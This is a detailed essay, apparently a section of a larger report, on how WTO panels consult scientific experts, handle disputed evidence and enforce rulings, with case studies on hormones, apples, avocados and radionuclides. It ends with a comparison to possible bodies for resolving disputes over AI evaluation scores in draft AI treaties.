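WTO panellists have to give reasons for their decisions, unlike the delegates who would vote on a test-ban inspection. Panels have had to decide whether governments had good scientific grounds for banning hormone-treated beef or restricting imports of apples and avocados. Panellists normally specialise in trade, not science, so they usually consult scientists to understand the evidence in such cases.

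### The rules on expert advice

The main rule is Article 13 of the Dispute Settlement Understanding, the agreement that governs WTO disputes. A panel can ask any person or organisation for information or technical advice, but it must first tell the government of the country where they are based. It can consult experts individually. If a party raises a scientific or technical question of fact, the panel can also ask an expert review group for a written report.

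Appendix 4 of the Understanding sets the rules for these groups. Members must have professional standing in the field. They serve as individuals and may not take instructions from any government. Officials of the disputing governments can't join, and citizens of the disputing countries can join only if both sides agree or the panel can't find the expertise elsewhere. The group shows the parties a draft and considers their comments before it reports to the panel, which does not have to follow the group's advice.

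Cases about food safety and animal and plant health also come under the Sanitary and Phytosanitary (SPS) Agreement. Article 11.2 says that a panel facing scientific or technical issues "should seek advice from experts", whom it chooses in consultation with the parties. In *Experts in WTO Dispute Settlement*, Marceau and Hawkins (2012) found that panels had appointed experts in all but one SPS case. Across all subjects, panels had consulted scientists in at least 13 of the 206 disputes that had reached a panel by May 2012.

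Governments have also created more specialised sources of advice, some of which limit a panel's freedom to disagree.

| Source of advice | What the panel must do with it | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Individual scientists | Decide how much weight to give it | At least 13 disputes by May 2012 |
| International organisations | Usually the same | At least 19 more disputes by May 2012 |
| Expert review group | The same | None by August 2022 |
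| Technical Committee on Customs Valuation | Take its report into consideration | None by 2012 |
| Permanent Group of Experts on subsidies | Accept its conclusions unchanged | None by 2012 |

The Permanent Group's five members can tell a panel whether a subsidy is prohibited. Marceau and Hawkins presume that panels avoid the group because they would have to accept its answer on the legal question as well as the factual one.

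### Individual experts or a group

According to the WTO's index of its case law, no panel had set up an expert review group by August 2022, and the December 2024 edition lists none since. Panels still consult experts, however. For example, the WTO's *Panama*, the panel report on Panama's restrictions on food from Costa Rica, has a section on the panel's consultations with experts.

In the first case about hormones in beef, *EC – Hormones*, the panel consulted scientists individually because it wanted to hear a range of opinions. The Appellate Body, which heard appeals at the time, confirmed in 1998 that a panel could do this and write its own procedure. Marceau and Hawkins add that panels may consult experts individually to save money and time. Individual consultation also gives a panel more experts to choose from. Citizens of the disputing countries served as experts in the hormones case,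 although Appendix 4 would normally have kept them out of an expert review group unless both sides agreed.

The disadvantage of consulting experts separately is that the panel has to compare their answers itself. When the hormones dispute returned to the WTO, the European Union asked for an expert group. The panel refused, consulted six scientists separately and then admitted that it was "not in a position to evaluate the scientific data" behind the EU's ban. A group would have had to discuss its differences and write one report, which could have listed the points every member accepted, the points they disputed and why they disagreed. The parties could have challenged those statements before the panel relied on them.

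A group can also hide disagreement, because members who want an agreed text may drop an unpopular opinion. To avoid this, a panel could consult scientists individually and then ask them for a joint list of where they agree and disagree, which Article 13 does not prohibit.

### From nominations to a joint meeting

In 2015 Costa Rica restricted imports of Mexican avocados to keep out the avocado sunblotch viroid, an infectious particle that causes disease in avocado trees. When Mexico brought a case, *Costa Rica – Avocados*, the two governments disagreed about whether the panel needed scientists. Mexico considered the dispute fundamentally scientific, while Costa Rica thought it was of a "highly legal nature" and saw no question that required experts. The panel consulted experts anyway because its members lacked the knowledge to assess the facts, according to the WTO's index. A panel can therefore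 consult experts even when a party objects.

The WTO published the panel's procedure, which resembles earlier practice. The panel could ask international organisations and both governments to suggest names, but the governments were not to contact the candidates about the dispute. Each candidate had to disclose financial and professional interests, active membership of campaigning groups, public statements on the issues, and any potential pressure from an employer or family. Both governments received the declarations and could raise "compelling objections". The panel made the final choice and excluded anyone it believed had a conflict of interest. The contents list of the WTO's published report shows that the panel consulted individual experts and the secretariat of the International Plant Protection Convention, which is responsible for standards on plant pests.

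The panel wrote the questions, though each government could suggest a limited number of them. The panel could show the experts the governments' submissions in confidence. The experts answered in writing, and answered only the questions they knew enough about. They could ask the governments for more facts, but only through the panel. Both governments could then comment on the answers.

Before any joint meeting, each expert was to receive these comments and the other experts' answers. At the meeting, the experts could make opening statements, and then the governments and the panel could question them. The panel could also let the experts question each other, which gives non-scientists a good chance to find out whether two answers conflict or only use different words.

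WTO staff compile the written answers and prepare a full transcript of the meeting, and the experts check both for accuracy. Under the avocado panel's procedure, these documents go into the case record but are not annexed to the published report. Outsiders can therefore read only what the panel quotes or summarises, so it is hard for them to tell whether the panel has represented the experts fairly.

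The number of experts varies. The trade lawyer Joost Pauwelyn, whom Marceau and Hawkins cite, recommends three for each scientific field. Experts can be hard to find because the pay is apparently low and scientists do the work mainly for the prestige. Consulting them has sometimes doubled the time a panel takes.

### What experts may not decide

A panel can't rely on its experts to rule for a government that has not made the necessary argument. In *Japan – Agricultural Products II*, the United States challenged Japan's requirement that exporters test their pest treatment separately on each variety of fruit. The panel's experts described the simpler alternative of measuring how much of the fumigant each variety absorbed. The panel relied on this alternative in ruling that Japan's requirement restricted trade more than necessary. The Appellate Body reversed that ruling because the United States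 had not argued for the alternative.

The Appellate Body overturned that finding in 1999 because the United States had never proposed the alternative. A government that brings a complaint has to present a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence and argument to win if the other side does not answer. Experts can help a panel understand that case but can't supply what is missing from it. Oddly, this can sometimes force a panel to ignore a good scientific idea because it came from an expert rather than the complaining government. But Japan was entitled to know what it had to answer, and a panel is no longer neutral if it develops its own arguments against one party.

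Experts also can't decide whether a government has broken the rules. In *Australia – Apples*, a dispute over Australian restrictions on apples from New Zealand, the panel asked its experts whether Australia could achieve its chosen level of protection by importing only mature apples without symptoms of disease. The Appellate Body had reservations about this question because the answer would determine whether Australia had broken the SPS Agreement. The experts could estimate how much risk would remain, but the panel had to decide whether that risk was within the level Australia had chosen. That decision requires legal judgement when a government describes the level in words such as "very low".

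A panel may ask experts about more than science, so the line between expert advice and legal interpretation is not always easy to draw. In *India – Agricultural Products*, the panel asked the World Organisation for Animal Health what its own code meant. India objected that this was a question of interpretation, but the Appellate Body allowed it because the rules don't limit consultations to scientific matters. An organisation can therefore explain its own standard, but the panel has to decide what follows under WTO law.

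### When a party withholds information

Experts often need data that the parties control. In *Canada – Aircraft*, Canada argued that it had no legal duty to provide information the panel requested, because Article 13 says only that a member "should respond promptly and fully". The Appellate Body ruled that "should" in Article 13 creates a duty.

A panel can take a party's refusal to provide information into account, though it can't search a ministry's offices. In *US – Wheat Gluten*, the Appellate Body said that such a refusal is an important fact when the panel decides what to infer. If a government withholds the test results behind its own claim, for example, the panel may conclude that the results would not have supported it. A WTO panel therefore has an advantage over the commission that dealt with Russia's 9M729 missile, which could not officially conclude anything from missing flight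 data unless Russia agreed.

A panel's request can extend to the data behind a party's evidence, as it did in *Australia – Tobacco Plain Packaging*. Ukraine had submitted reports on the effects of Australia's rules for cigarette packets. Australia wanted the underlying data to test the reports' claims, and had tried without success to get it from the private bodies that collected it. At the panel's request, Ukraine handed over the datasets and some of the related code in November 2014, and more code followed over the next few weeks. The panel had special rules to protect confidential information. It also rejected Australia's view that the panel's powers did not cover data behind independent, peer-reviewed articles.

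The panel was less helpful to Ukraine and the Dominican Republic when they asked for data they thought Australia held. It told them to ask the researchers first, because they had not shown that they had already done so.

Owners of information can set conditions on its use, but a tribunal may decline to use it on those terms. In a copyright dispute involving the United States, an organisation that collected royalties gave the arbitrators data on the condition that its lawyers could check any document before publication. The arbitrators concluded that this could include their own award. According to the WTO's index, they decided not to use the data because their deliberations were confidential and because accepting the condition might make evidence harder to obtain in later cases.

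### Two experts who had worked on the disputed assessment

The strictest ruling on experts' independence came in the second hormones case. After losing the first case in 1998, the EU replaced its ban in 2003 with a new law based on further studies. The new law permanently banned meat from cattle given the hormone oestradiol-17β to make them grow faster, and provisionally banned meat from cattle given any of five other hormones. The United States and Canada did not accept that this law complied with the 1998 ruling and kept their trade sanctions, so the EU brought a case against them.

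The panel in *United States – Continued Suspension* spent about four months searching for experts, according to the WTO Appellate Body's 2008 report. It first asked three international bodies for names, including JECFA, a committee of scientists that advises the UN's food and health organisations on additives and drug residues in food. Only 11 candidates were interested and available, and the parties disagreed about them, so the panel asked the parties for names as well. The search produced 71 names in all. Forty people were available, and 35 sent in their CVs and declarations of interest. All but one of the 35 drew an objection from at least one party.

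In March 2006 the panel chose six experts, including Jacques Boisseau and Alan Boobis. Both had served on JECFA when it evaluated hormones in the dispute. Boisseau had helped evaluate all six hormones and chaired the 1999 session, while Boobis had worked on four and helped write the 1999 report. The EU mainly argued that JECFA's evaluations were outdated or used the wrong approach, so it objected that the panel was asking the two men to judge criticism of their own work.

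The panel replied that it needed people who knew JECFA's evaluations well. It added that scientists are used to reviewing studies that contradict their own, and that JECFA reached its conclusions by consensus, so no single member was responsible for them. Canada warned that excluding such people would leave too few candidates.

The Appellate Body rejected these arguments. The panel had asked Boisseau and Boobis about the EU's risk assessment as well as JECFA's, and the two experts had used JECFA's conclusions as their benchmark. The parties disagreed about whether there was enough evidence to assess the five provisionally banned hormones. When asked about this, Boobis answered that at JECFA "in our view we had enough information to complete a risk assessment".

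An expert is disqualified if the facts give an objective reason to doubt their independence or impartiality. The Appellate Body did not count strong opinions as such a reason, since it expected experts to have them. It also accepted Boobis's links to drug companies, because the EU had not shown that those companies were connected with makers of the hormones or other veterinary drugs. It objected to the two men's direct part in the evaluations at the centre of the dispute.

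The Appellate Body ruled that consulting the two experts had denied the EU a fair hearing. This alone could have invalidated the panel's scientific findings, because the panel had relied heavily on their answers. The ruling seems right even if both men answered honestly, since the losing side could hardly have trusted the result. Asking JECFA as an organisation was a better way to learn about its work, and the panel had also done that. It could then have left scientists who had worked on neither JECFA's assessment nor the EU's to compare the two.

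### How far a panel re-examines the science

The questions a panel should ask its independent experts depend on the standard of review, which is how far a tribunal re-examines a party's scientific judgement instead of accepting it. In theory, a panel could repeat a government's risk assessment to see whether it gets the same answer, or accept whatever the government's scientists concluded.

In the 1998 *Hormones* case, the EU argued that panels should defer to any reasonable scientific judgement on complex health risks. The Appellate Body rejected both full deference and a fresh review of the evidence, because Article 11 of the Dispute Settlement Understanding requires "an objective assessment of the facts". It allowed governments to rely on a minority view held by qualified and respected scientists. Governments did not have to show that a risk exceeded a minimum size, but they needed more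 than the theoretical uncertainty that always remains. The EU lost because its studies showed a general risk of cancer from the hormones but did not address the residues in treated meat.

The 1998 ruling gave panels little help with scientists who disagreed. In the second case, the panel sometimes followed the majority of its experts, and otherwise chose the opinion that it found most specific and best supported. The Appellate Body decided in 2008 that this was the wrong approach. The panel should not have asked whether the EU's risk assessment was correct, only whether it was "supported by coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence". It described four steps:

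1. The panel identifies the scientific basis of the government's measure.
2. It checks that this basis comes from a respected and qualified source and is rigorous enough to count as legitimate science, even if most scientists disagree with it.
3. It examines whether the reasoning is objective and coherent, and whether the evidence supports the conclusions.
4. It decides whether the results of the risk assessment sufficiently justify the measure.

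Experts can help with all four steps, but the panel may not use them to test whether the experts themselves would have carried out the risk assessment the same way and reached the same conclusions.

The EU believed that oestradiol-17β could damage DNA and that no safe dose could therefore be established. The United States and Canada believed that a safe dose existed and was higher than the amount found in meat. Boobis, one of the panel's experts, saw no good evidence of such damage in living organisms. Another expert, Cogliano, told the panel that the two sides were using different assumptions to interpret the same evidence, and that neither position "has been demonstrated by the scientific evidence".

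Suppose four of six experts think there is a safe dose, while two consider the EU's position legitimate science. A panel that followed the majority would rule against the EU. Under the 2008 test, the EU's position would pass the second step, and the panel would then ask whether the EU reasoned coherently from DNA damage to a danger from treated beef. The EU could still lose on that question. Guttenplan, an expert more sympathetic to its case, thought the EU had thoroughly identified the possible harms but had weak evidence that they would occur. The Appellate Body reversed the panel's findings without deciding whether the ban was lawful.

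The avocado panel applied the same test and still found against Costa Rica in 2022. It concluded that some of the material Costa Rica relied on was not legitimate science, and that Costa Rica had failed to take available scientific evidence into account.

That case also included a contested measurement. Mexico submitted evidence that the viroid was already present in Costa Rica, which would have undermined the reason for keeping Mexican avocados out. According to Tomohiko Kobayashi's summary for Japan's trade ministry, the panel found that this evidence did not prove the viroid's presence, because of limits in the reliability of the analysis and in the accuracy and relevance of the results. Mexico still won the case. The panel had to judge the quality of Costa Rica's risk assessment, which did not require establishing whether any Costa Rican tree was infected.

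### Objections from both sides

Governments that restrict imports on health grounds complain that panels interfere too much. In the second hormones case, the EU accused the panel of becoming "the jury on the correct science" and of choosing arbitrarily between scientists in a genuine controversy. The United States and Canada replied that deciding how much weight to give each expert was the panel's job. The Appellate Body largely sided with the EU on this point, but it did not adopt the EU's test, under which any reasonable scientific basis would have been enough.

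Exporting countries worry about the opposite, that a government can restrict imports to protect its farmers and then find a respectable scientist to justify the restrictions. Mexico suspected Costa Rica of something similar in the avocado case. It pointed out that its avocados had entered Costa Rica for more than 20 years without a reported case of the viroid, and that Costa Rican production had grown by more than 900 per cent since the restrictions began.

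The best reply to the exporters is that a government needs coherent reasoning as well as a respectable scientist. Costa Rica's reasoning was not coherent. Panama also lost in December 2024, when a panel ruled on its restrictions on Costa Rican strawberries, pineapples, bananas and plantains. Panama had argued that the restrictions were provisional because there was too little scientific evidence. The panel rejected this argument and found that Panama had maintained its measures without sufficient scientific evidence, according to The Tico Times' *WTO Rules in Favor of Costa Rica in Trade Dispute Against Panama* (2024). Panama has appealed to the vacant Appellate Body. Other SPS rules also help exporters, such as the rule that a government may not restrict trade more than its chosen level of protection requires.

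The 2008 test is harder to defend against the objection that panellists still have to judge science. They no longer choose the correct theory, but they decide which theories are respectable, and have to rely on experts who may support a rival one. Still, whether a theory is respectable is an easier question than whether it is correct, because a scientist can often say honestly that a colleague's work is rigorous but probably wrong, as referees for scientific journals do.

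The independence rules also cause a practical problem. Pauwelyn has argued that the best experts have usually published on the question, so one party will object to them, and a panel that wants general agreement on its experts may end up with people who have never taken a position. Marceau and Hawkins answer that this may not be entirely bad, since choosing people with a known commitment can make the panel look biased. The Appellate Body's 2008 distinction also helps, because it lets a panel keep an expert with firm opinions but exclude one who helped write the disputed assessment.

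The WTO's rules of conduct don't cover the scientists and economists whom governments bring in their own delegations. These experts can call themselves independent and nobody checks whether they are, but the other side can challenge their evidence.

Panels might not show the parties the advice they get from the WTO's own economists. They consult these economists without recording it in their reports, and critics object that the parties get no chance to answer. Marceau and Hawkins reply that the Dispute Settlement Understanding makes the WTO's secretariat responsible for assisting panels, including with technical support. Marceau worked in the secretariat's legal division when she wrote this. The reply shows that panels may use such help, but it doesn't explain why panels should keep the advice from the parties when they share every answer from an outside scientist.

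## How long WTO rulings take and what makes them bind

Under WTO rules, a panel has nine months from its creation to publish a report. The panel on Europe's approval of genetically modified crops took 37 months. *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, a case history from the Office of the US Trade Representative, lists the causes. The governments jointly asked for more time, the panel needed months to find scientific experts, and comments on its draft came in late. The panel gave six different dates for finishing.

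### The timetable

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Talks between the two governments | 60 days, or 20 in urgent cases such as perishable goods |
| Members create a panel | At the second meeting that considers the request, at the latest |
| Choice of panellists | 20 days for the parties to agree; if they can't, 10 days for the Director-General to choose |
| Panel's work | Six months until the parties get the report, nine until publication |
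| Adoption or appeal | 60 days |
| Appeal | 60 days, or 90 at most |
| Adoption after an appeal | 30 days |
| "Reasonable period" for the loser to comply | Normally up to 15 months |
| Compliance panel, if the parties disagree about the loser's changes | 90 days |
| Arbitration on the amount of retaliation | 60 days after the reasonable period ends |

A case that kept to these limits would take about a year, or 15 months with an appeal, before the loser's time to comply began. In *Trade Justice Delayed Is Trade Justice Denied*, Bacchus and Lester (2019) compared the WTO's first ten panel reports with the ten most recent. The first ten took 226 to 455 days from the panel's creation to publication, and the recent ones took 365 to 1,117. Appeals slowed too, from 57–114 days to 117–170. They suggest cases take longer because governments now make more claims in each one, there is more case law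 to argue about, and private lawyers play a larger role.

Delay favours a government that is breaking the rules, because a WTO ruling normally requires it to change its future conduct, not to pay for the trade that others have already lost. Bacchus and Lester say this amounts to a "free pass" of three years or more. They propose dropping the compulsory talks, the second hearing and the parties' review of the draft report. Those cuts would save some months, but they wouldn't shorten the search for scientists acceptable to both sides.

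### What makes a ruling binding

Before 1995, a government that lost a trade case could block the report, because adoption required a consensus that included the loser. Under the WTO's reverse consensus rule, members adopt a report unless everyone at the meeting agrees to reject it. Rejection would need the winner's agreement, so adoption is practically certain once the report comes up for a decision.

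The same rule applies to creating a panel, which *Dispute Settlement* (Van den Bossche, 2003) calls "quasi-automatic". On 24 November 2026, for example, the United States refused Brazil's first request for a panel on American tariffs, according to the WTO. If Brazil asks again, the United States can't block the panel alone.

An adopted ruling creates a legal duty to comply, but the losing government has to change its own law because the ruling doesn't repeal it. The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* ranks the possible outcomes. The best is a settlement that both sides accept and that respects the trade agreements. Failing that, the loser should withdraw the offending measure. It can offer compensation, such as lower tariffs on other goods, but only temporarily. The last resort is retaliation, in which the winner suspends some of its trade obligations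 towards the loser.

If the loser changes its rules and the winner finds the change inadequate, a compliance panel decides, made up of the original panellists where possible. If the loser does nothing, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, which members also grant by reverse consensus. The loser can dispute the amount before arbitrators, who must set it at the level of the harm, and their decision is final. Retaliation is therefore meant to restore balance and put pressure on the loser rather than punish it.

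The pressure to comply with a ruling depends on how much the losing side sells to the winning side. In 2007 arbitrators let Antigua and Barbuda suspend obligations worth $21 million a year over American restrictions on online gambling. Although that is a lot for a small island state, it is almost nothing for the United States, which did not lift the restrictions.

### Six scientific cases

| Case | Panel requested | Panel report | Result on the science | What the restricting state did |
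|---|---|---|---|---|
| *EC – Hormones* | April 1996 | August 1997 | The EU had not properly assessed the risk from treated beef | Kept the ban, suffered retaliation, later opened a beef quota |
| *Japan – Apples* | May 2002 | July 2003 | Too little evidence for Japan's rules against a plant disease | Changed the rules, lost again in 2005, then settled |
| *EC – Biotech* | August 2003 | September 2006 | National bans lacked proper risk assessments | Settled with Canada and Argentina, but not fully with the United States |
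| *Australia – Apples* | December 2007 | August 2010 | Australia's risk analysis lacked adequate scientific support | Let in New Zealand apples in 2011 |
| *Korea – Radionuclides* | August 2015 | February 2018 | The panel found South Korea's bans on Japanese fish too strict; the Appellate Body overturned this in 2019 | Kept the bans |
| *Costa Rica – Avocados* | November 2018 | April 2022 | Costa Rica's restrictions lacked a sound scientific basis | Did not appeal, and reportedly reopened its market |

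The panels took 14 to 41 months from the request to the report, and none met the nine-month limit. Four of the six cases also went to appeal. The avocado panel was the slowest and the only one to report after the Appellate Body had stopped working, though the pandemic probably accounts for some of the delay.

### Japan's second defeat over apples

Japan wanted to keep out fire blight, a bacterial disease of apple and pear trees. According to USTR's *Measures Affecting the Importation of Apples*, Japan required American growers to pass three orchard inspections a year, and they lost the right to export there if inspectors found the disease within 500 metres of the orchard. A WTO panel ruled against these restrictions in July 2003. Japan appealed on 28 August and lost the appeal 90 days later.

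The two governments agreed that Japan should comply by 30 June 2004. Japan then replaced the old rules with milder ones that still required a 10-metre buffer zone, orchard inspections and chlorine treatment of the fruit, as USTR's *United States Succeeds in Removing Japan's Barriers to US Apples* describes. The United States asked for a compliance panel and, as a precaution, for permission to retaliate. The retaliation request went to arbitration, which both sides soon suspended until the panel had reported.

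The compliance panel took almost 11 months instead of 90 days, mainly because it had to consult scientists again. In June 2005 it found that Japan could protect its orchards by accepting only mature apples without symptoms. Japan issued new rules in August, and the two governments notified a settlement on the 30th. The United States had first asked for talks three and a half years earlier and never had to retaliate.

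Calvin and Krissoff (2005), in *Resolution of the U.S.-Japan Apple Dispute*, judged that the new rules complied with the ruling. They estimated that Japan would eventually import an extra $144 million of apples a year on average, with a wide range of possible results.

The apple dispute between the United States and Japan is the best example of a WTO ruling that settled a technical argument. The ruling worked partly because the question was narrow (whether a healthy-looking ripe apple can spread fire blight) and most of the evidence supported the same answer. The compliance panel also mattered, because without it Japan could have replaced one unjustified rule with another and forced the United States to start a new case.

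### The hormones case from start to finish

The dispute over hormone-treated beef began before the WTO existed. When Europe's ban took effect for American beef in 1989, the United States put 100 per cent tariffs on selected European foods and kept them until 1996, according to the Congressional Research Service (2012). The United States asked for a WTO panel in April 1996, and the panel ruled in its favour in August 1997. The EU lost its appeal in January 1998, and WTO members adopted the ruling on 13 February.

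An arbitrator gave the EU 15 months, until 13 May 1999, to comply. The EU used the time to commission new studies and kept the ban. Four days after the deadline, the United States asked to suspend tariff concessions on $202 million of trade a year. According to the WTO arbitrators' decision, the EU replied that the ban cost American exporters at most $53.3 million.

The arbitrators now had to settle a disputed measurement themselves. They estimated how much beef Americans would have sold without the ban, which nobody could observe, and subtracted actual sales. They arrived at $116.8 million a year for the United States and C$11.3 million for Canada, which had asked for C$75 million. Both retaliated at these levels from the summer of 1999, as the European Commission's *WT/DS48* confirms. The rules made the result final, whether or not either side accepted the method as correct. This settled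 the amount within two months, while the scientific argument continued for years.

The United States again imposed 100 per cent tariffs on a list of European foods, including Roquefort cheese, this time with WTO permission. Roquefort makers had no influence over the beef ban, and the tariffs didn't directly help American ranchers, who still couldn't sell hormone-treated beef in Europe. Retaliation of this kind works only if the injured exporters persuade their governments to give way, and in Europe they had to compete with consumers who didn't want hormones in their beef.

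In November 2004 the EU complained that its new 2003 law should have ended the retaliation. The complaint exposed a gap in the rules, which require retaliation to end once the offending measure is gone but don't specify who has to prove that it is. The EU argued that the retaliating governments had to start a new case. Those governments replied that the EU had only declared itself in compliance.

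In October 2008 the Appellate Body ruled that retaliation could continue because nobody had established that the EU had removed the breach, according to InforMEA's *United States — Continued Suspension of Obligations in the EC — Hormones Dispute* (2008). It recommended a compliance panel, which either side could request. The next month, the EU told WTO members that the ruling had brought the parties closer to a solution but had not finally resolved the dispute, according to the WTO (2008). The EU was right that a solution was closer, although the one the parties reached was commercial.

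In May 2009 the EU and the United States agreed on a quota for high-quality beef from cattle raised without the hormones. Exporters could sell 20,000 tonnes a year in the EU duty-free, rising to 45,000 tonnes in 2012. In return, the United States reduced its extra tariffs and ended them by 2011. Canada made a similar deal in 2011 and got an additional 1,500 tonnes, later raised to 3,200.

The quota was open to other countries, and Australia and several South American exporters soon filled much of it. In 2016 the United States began taking steps to restore its tariffs. A 2019 agreement reserved part of the quota for American beef, starting at 18,500 tonnes in 2020 and rising to 35,000 over seven years. The EU kept its ban throughout.

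The EU therefore kept a measure that the WTO had ruled against, first at its exporters' expense and then by granting access to its beef market. Both sides could accept this result without agreeing about oestradiol. European and American regulators still disagree about whether residues in treated beef are dangerous.

### Where the science stayed disputed

The panel on genetically modified crops did not decide whether the crops were safe, which was the question most Europeans cared about. The EU "categorically denied" that it had stopped approving new crops between June 1999 and August 2003, but the panel found that it had, and that this had caused undue delay. The panel also found undue delay for 24 of the 27 products named by the complaining governments. It ruled against bans in individual EU countries because they were not based on proper risk assessments.

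Nobody appealed the ruling, and the EU got a year to comply, which the parties then extended several times. In January 2008 the United States asked for permission to retaliate. The EU disputed the amount, and in February the two sides suspended the arbitration. Canada and Argentina later settled. The EU was still filing progress reports nearly 15 years after the ruling, including *European Communities* (2021), and USTR lists the American case as pending. A finding about delay can make a government process applications faster, but the public and individual EU countries can still reject the product.

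*Korea – Radionuclides* shows that a government can win even when the measurements support its opponent's case. After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, South Korea banned fish from eight Japanese prefectures and required extra tests on other food. Japan argued that testing for radioactive caesium would protect Korean consumers adequately. The panel consulted experts and agreed with Japan.

But South Korea had defined its level of protection by three aims: keeping the dose below 1 millisievert a year, keeping contamination as low as reasonably achievable, and keeping it at the levels found in an ordinary environment. The Appellate Body ruled that the panel had concentrated on the dose and neglected the other two aims. It overturned the main findings against South Korea without deciding whether Japan's tests would have met all three.

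The dispute between Japan and South Korea was about rules, and more samples would not have changed the outcome. The Appellate Body did not find that Japanese fish was unsafe, as Japan pointed out afterwards, or that South Korea needed the bans. If an agreement sets both a numerical limit and a vaguer aim, a party can accept every measurement and still say that the aim isn't met.

Of the five states or blocs in the table, Japan and Australia changed their rules after losing, and Costa Rica apparently did too. All three had restricted fruit imports to keep out plant diseases, mainly to protect their own growers. The EU and South Korea resisted rulings on food that many of their voters were afraid to eat. Six cases are too few to prove a pattern, but they suggest that a government can more easily obey a technical ruling when only an industry objects.

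Defenders of the system can fairly answer that it was meant to decide whether a restriction is lawful and what governments may do if it isn't, not to settle scientific questions. Even in the hormones case, the ruling limited the conflict to a fixed sum and kept it from spreading to other trade. These cases offer little support for the stronger claim that a binding ruling makes the losing side accept the science.

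### Appeals that nobody can hear

Reverse consensus prevents a single member from blocking a ruling, but members appoint the judges who hear appeals by ordinary consensus, so one objection is enough to keep a seat empty. The United States has blocked appointments this way. An appeal needs three judges, and only one remained after the terms of two others ended on 10 December 2019.

The US government complains that the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that members had never agreed to. It has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019, according to the WTO. The 132 members who want to fill the seats reply that the rules oblige them to do so while talks on reform continue. Their legal argument is strong. The American complaint isn't frivolous, but the blockade also stops appeals unrelated to it.

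Governments can still appeal a panel's report. Members then can't adopt the report until the appeal is over, and with no judges to hear it, the appeal never ends. Lawyers call this appealing "into the void". The loser then has no duty to comply, and the winner can't get permission to retaliate. In practice, losing governments can again block reports, a power they lost in 1995.

Panama's appeal over its restrictions on Costa Rican fruit, for example, has left the panel's December 2024 report neither adopted nor overturned. A panel's findings in such a case remain public and may still embarrass the loser, but they have no more legal force than an expert opinion.

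Some governments have looked for other ways to apply pressure. Since 2021, EU law has allowed the European Commission to retaliate against a country that appeals a ruling to the WTO's defunct Appellate Body and refuses arbitration. This gives the EU some leverage, but it also lets the EU decide when its own retaliation is justified, which the WTO's system was meant to prevent.

### The interim arrangement

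In 2020 a group of WTO members created the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, committing to send any appeals in disputes between them to arbitration. The arbitrators for each appeal are chosen at random from a standing pool of ten. Their decision is binding, and the WTO's ordinary rules on compliance and retaliation apply.

Cambodia joined the arrangement in September 2026, bringing it to 62 members that account for 60.4 per cent of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). Members include China, Japan, Britain, Brazil and the EU, but not the United States.

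Few disputes have reached an appeal under the arrangement. Its arbitrators decided one in December 2022 about Colombia's duties on frozen fries from Europe, and another in July 2025 about Chinese court orders in patent cases. In 2022 Türkiye and the EU used a separate agreement to arbitrate an appeal about medicines. None of the three decisions depended on a scientific disagreement about a health risk, so nobody knows how the arbitrators would review a panel's use of experts.

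The small number of cases doesn't necessarily mean the arrangement has failed, because a government that can't block a ruling by appealing to the defunct Appellate Body has more reason to settle or accept the panel's report. Costa Rica and Mexico, for example, had agreed to send any appeal over avocados to arbitration, and Costa Rica did not appeal. But the arrangement works because its members want binding rulings, and it can't compel a government that doesn't want them.

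### Reform talks in 2026

In June 2022 trade ministers promised to have a fully working dispute system by 2024. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) covers the talks that followed. A Guatemalan diplomat, Marco Molina, led them informally until his government reportedly dismissed him in February 2024. Usha Dwarka-Canabady of Mauritius took over, and members missed the deadline. Their positions had moved closer only on making the system easier for developing countries to use, and differences remained even on that. A ministerial conference in Yaoundé in March 2026 produced no meaningful result on reform.

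In October 2026, the general talks on WTO reform had four tracks, none of them on dispute settlement (WTO, 2026). Members discuss that subject separately, so far mostly in information sessions. On 30 November, Director-General Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala warned that progress in the WTO's negotiations was too slow (WTO, *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial*, 2026). The next ministerial conference is due in 2028.

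One proposal at the 27 October session was to make panel reports final. Losing governments could then no longer block a ruling by appealing to the defunct Appellate Body, and cases would end months sooner. But nobody could correct a panel's mistakes. For example, the panel's findings in the second hormones case would have stood, even though the panel had relied on two experts who were not sufficiently independent.

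## How to set up a body for disputed AI evaluation scores

The four systems differ most in who decides and how quickly.

| | New START commission | OPCW | CTBT on-site inspection | WTO panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Two delegations with equal rights | A Council of 41 states and a Conference of all 193, with outside laboratories testing samples | A Council of 51 states | Normally three individuals, who can consult scientists |
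| Time limits | Two sessions a year, but no deadline for settling a question | 10 days to answer a question, 12 hours to stop an inspection, 84 hours on site | 96 hours to vote, at most 130 days to inspect | Nine months, but 14 to 41 from request to report in six scientific cases |
| Legal force | Signed agreements could bind both sides | The host can't refuse a challenge inspection, and the Conference can suspend a state's rights | The host must admit inspectors once 30 members approve | Binding once members adopt the report, though an appeal can now block adoption |
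| Record | Eight published technical agreements, with 97 converted weapons still in dispute when the treaty expired | Laboratories confirmed the Salisbury poison, ten years of talks resolved 7 of 26 Syrian issues, and nobody has requested a challenge inspection | No inspections, because the treaty is not in force | Japan and Australia changed their rules after losing, but the EU kept its ban on hormone-treated beef |

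Nobody designed these procedures for an object that its owner can copy, retrain or replace overnight, so an AI agreement would have to adapt whatever it borrowed.

### What AI treaty proposals provide

Drafters of AI treaties have written much more about detecting violations than about settling disputes over the evidence. The most detailed dispute clause is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Under Article XI, any member could question another about a possible violation. That member would have to acknowledge the question within 36 hours and answer it within 5 days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for an answer. If that didn't resolve the matter, an Executive Council could order closer monitoring, make the offender give up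 AI hardware or call for sanctions.

The Council would at first consist of the United States and China and act by consensus, so either country could block a finding against itself or a challenge inspection on its own territory. If the Council deadlocked, Article XII would still let a member with "credible evidence" of a forbidden project sabotage it or, as a last resort, attack the hardware. The drafters hope the short deadlines will persuade governments to wait for a ruling before acting.

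Evaluation scores play only a small part in the draft agreement that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published in July. Article XIII lets a technical body test models by methods it chooses, but it uses the results to adjust the limits on computing, not to judge whether a country has complied. The drafters would have preferred to limit what models can do, but concluded that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They acknowledged that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

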